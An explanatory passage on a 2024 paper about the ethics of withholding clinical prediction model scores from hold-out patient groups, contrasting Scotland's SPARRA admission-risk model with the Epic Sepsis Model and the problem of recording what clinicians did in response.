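*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out group. A simple random sample represents all patients, but asking for consent would probably bias it. Holding out whole clinics gives patients at the same clinic equal care, but creates a "postcode lottery" in which care depends on the clinic. Volunteers can consent, but they may differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

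In a clinical trial, researchers can justify random assignment because they don't yet know which treatment is better. This argument isn't available for an established model, because the hospital uses it in the belief that it helps. Chislett and colleagues argue instead that without a hold-out group the model may become inaccurate for all patients. They reach opposite verdicts on two real models:

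- SPARRA predicts the risk of emergency admission over the next year for people in Scotland, and family doctors receive its scores monthly. Withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm, because doctors weigh many other factors and have time to act. They consider a hold-out group more defensible here.
- The Epic Sepsis Model updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. They reject a hold-out group even if patients consent.

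Aslett and Liley, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the hold-out method, so the paper's support for the Scottish case isn't fully independent. The argument also doesn't solve the most dangerous cases. Models whose warnings save lives cause strong feedback, which makes a comparison group unaffected by their predictions more useful but harder to justify.

Much then depends on whether the hospital records what staff did. Chislett and colleagues doubt that health services can usually record this. With SPARRA, for example, a doctor might respond to a score with a phone call, a new prescription or nothing, and no record shows which of these the score prompted. The overconfidence chart and the monitoring of untreated patients both need a clearly defined treatment. Both methods may suit sepsis better, because hospitals record when a doctor orders antibiotics, but doctors also order them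 for unrecorded reasons.
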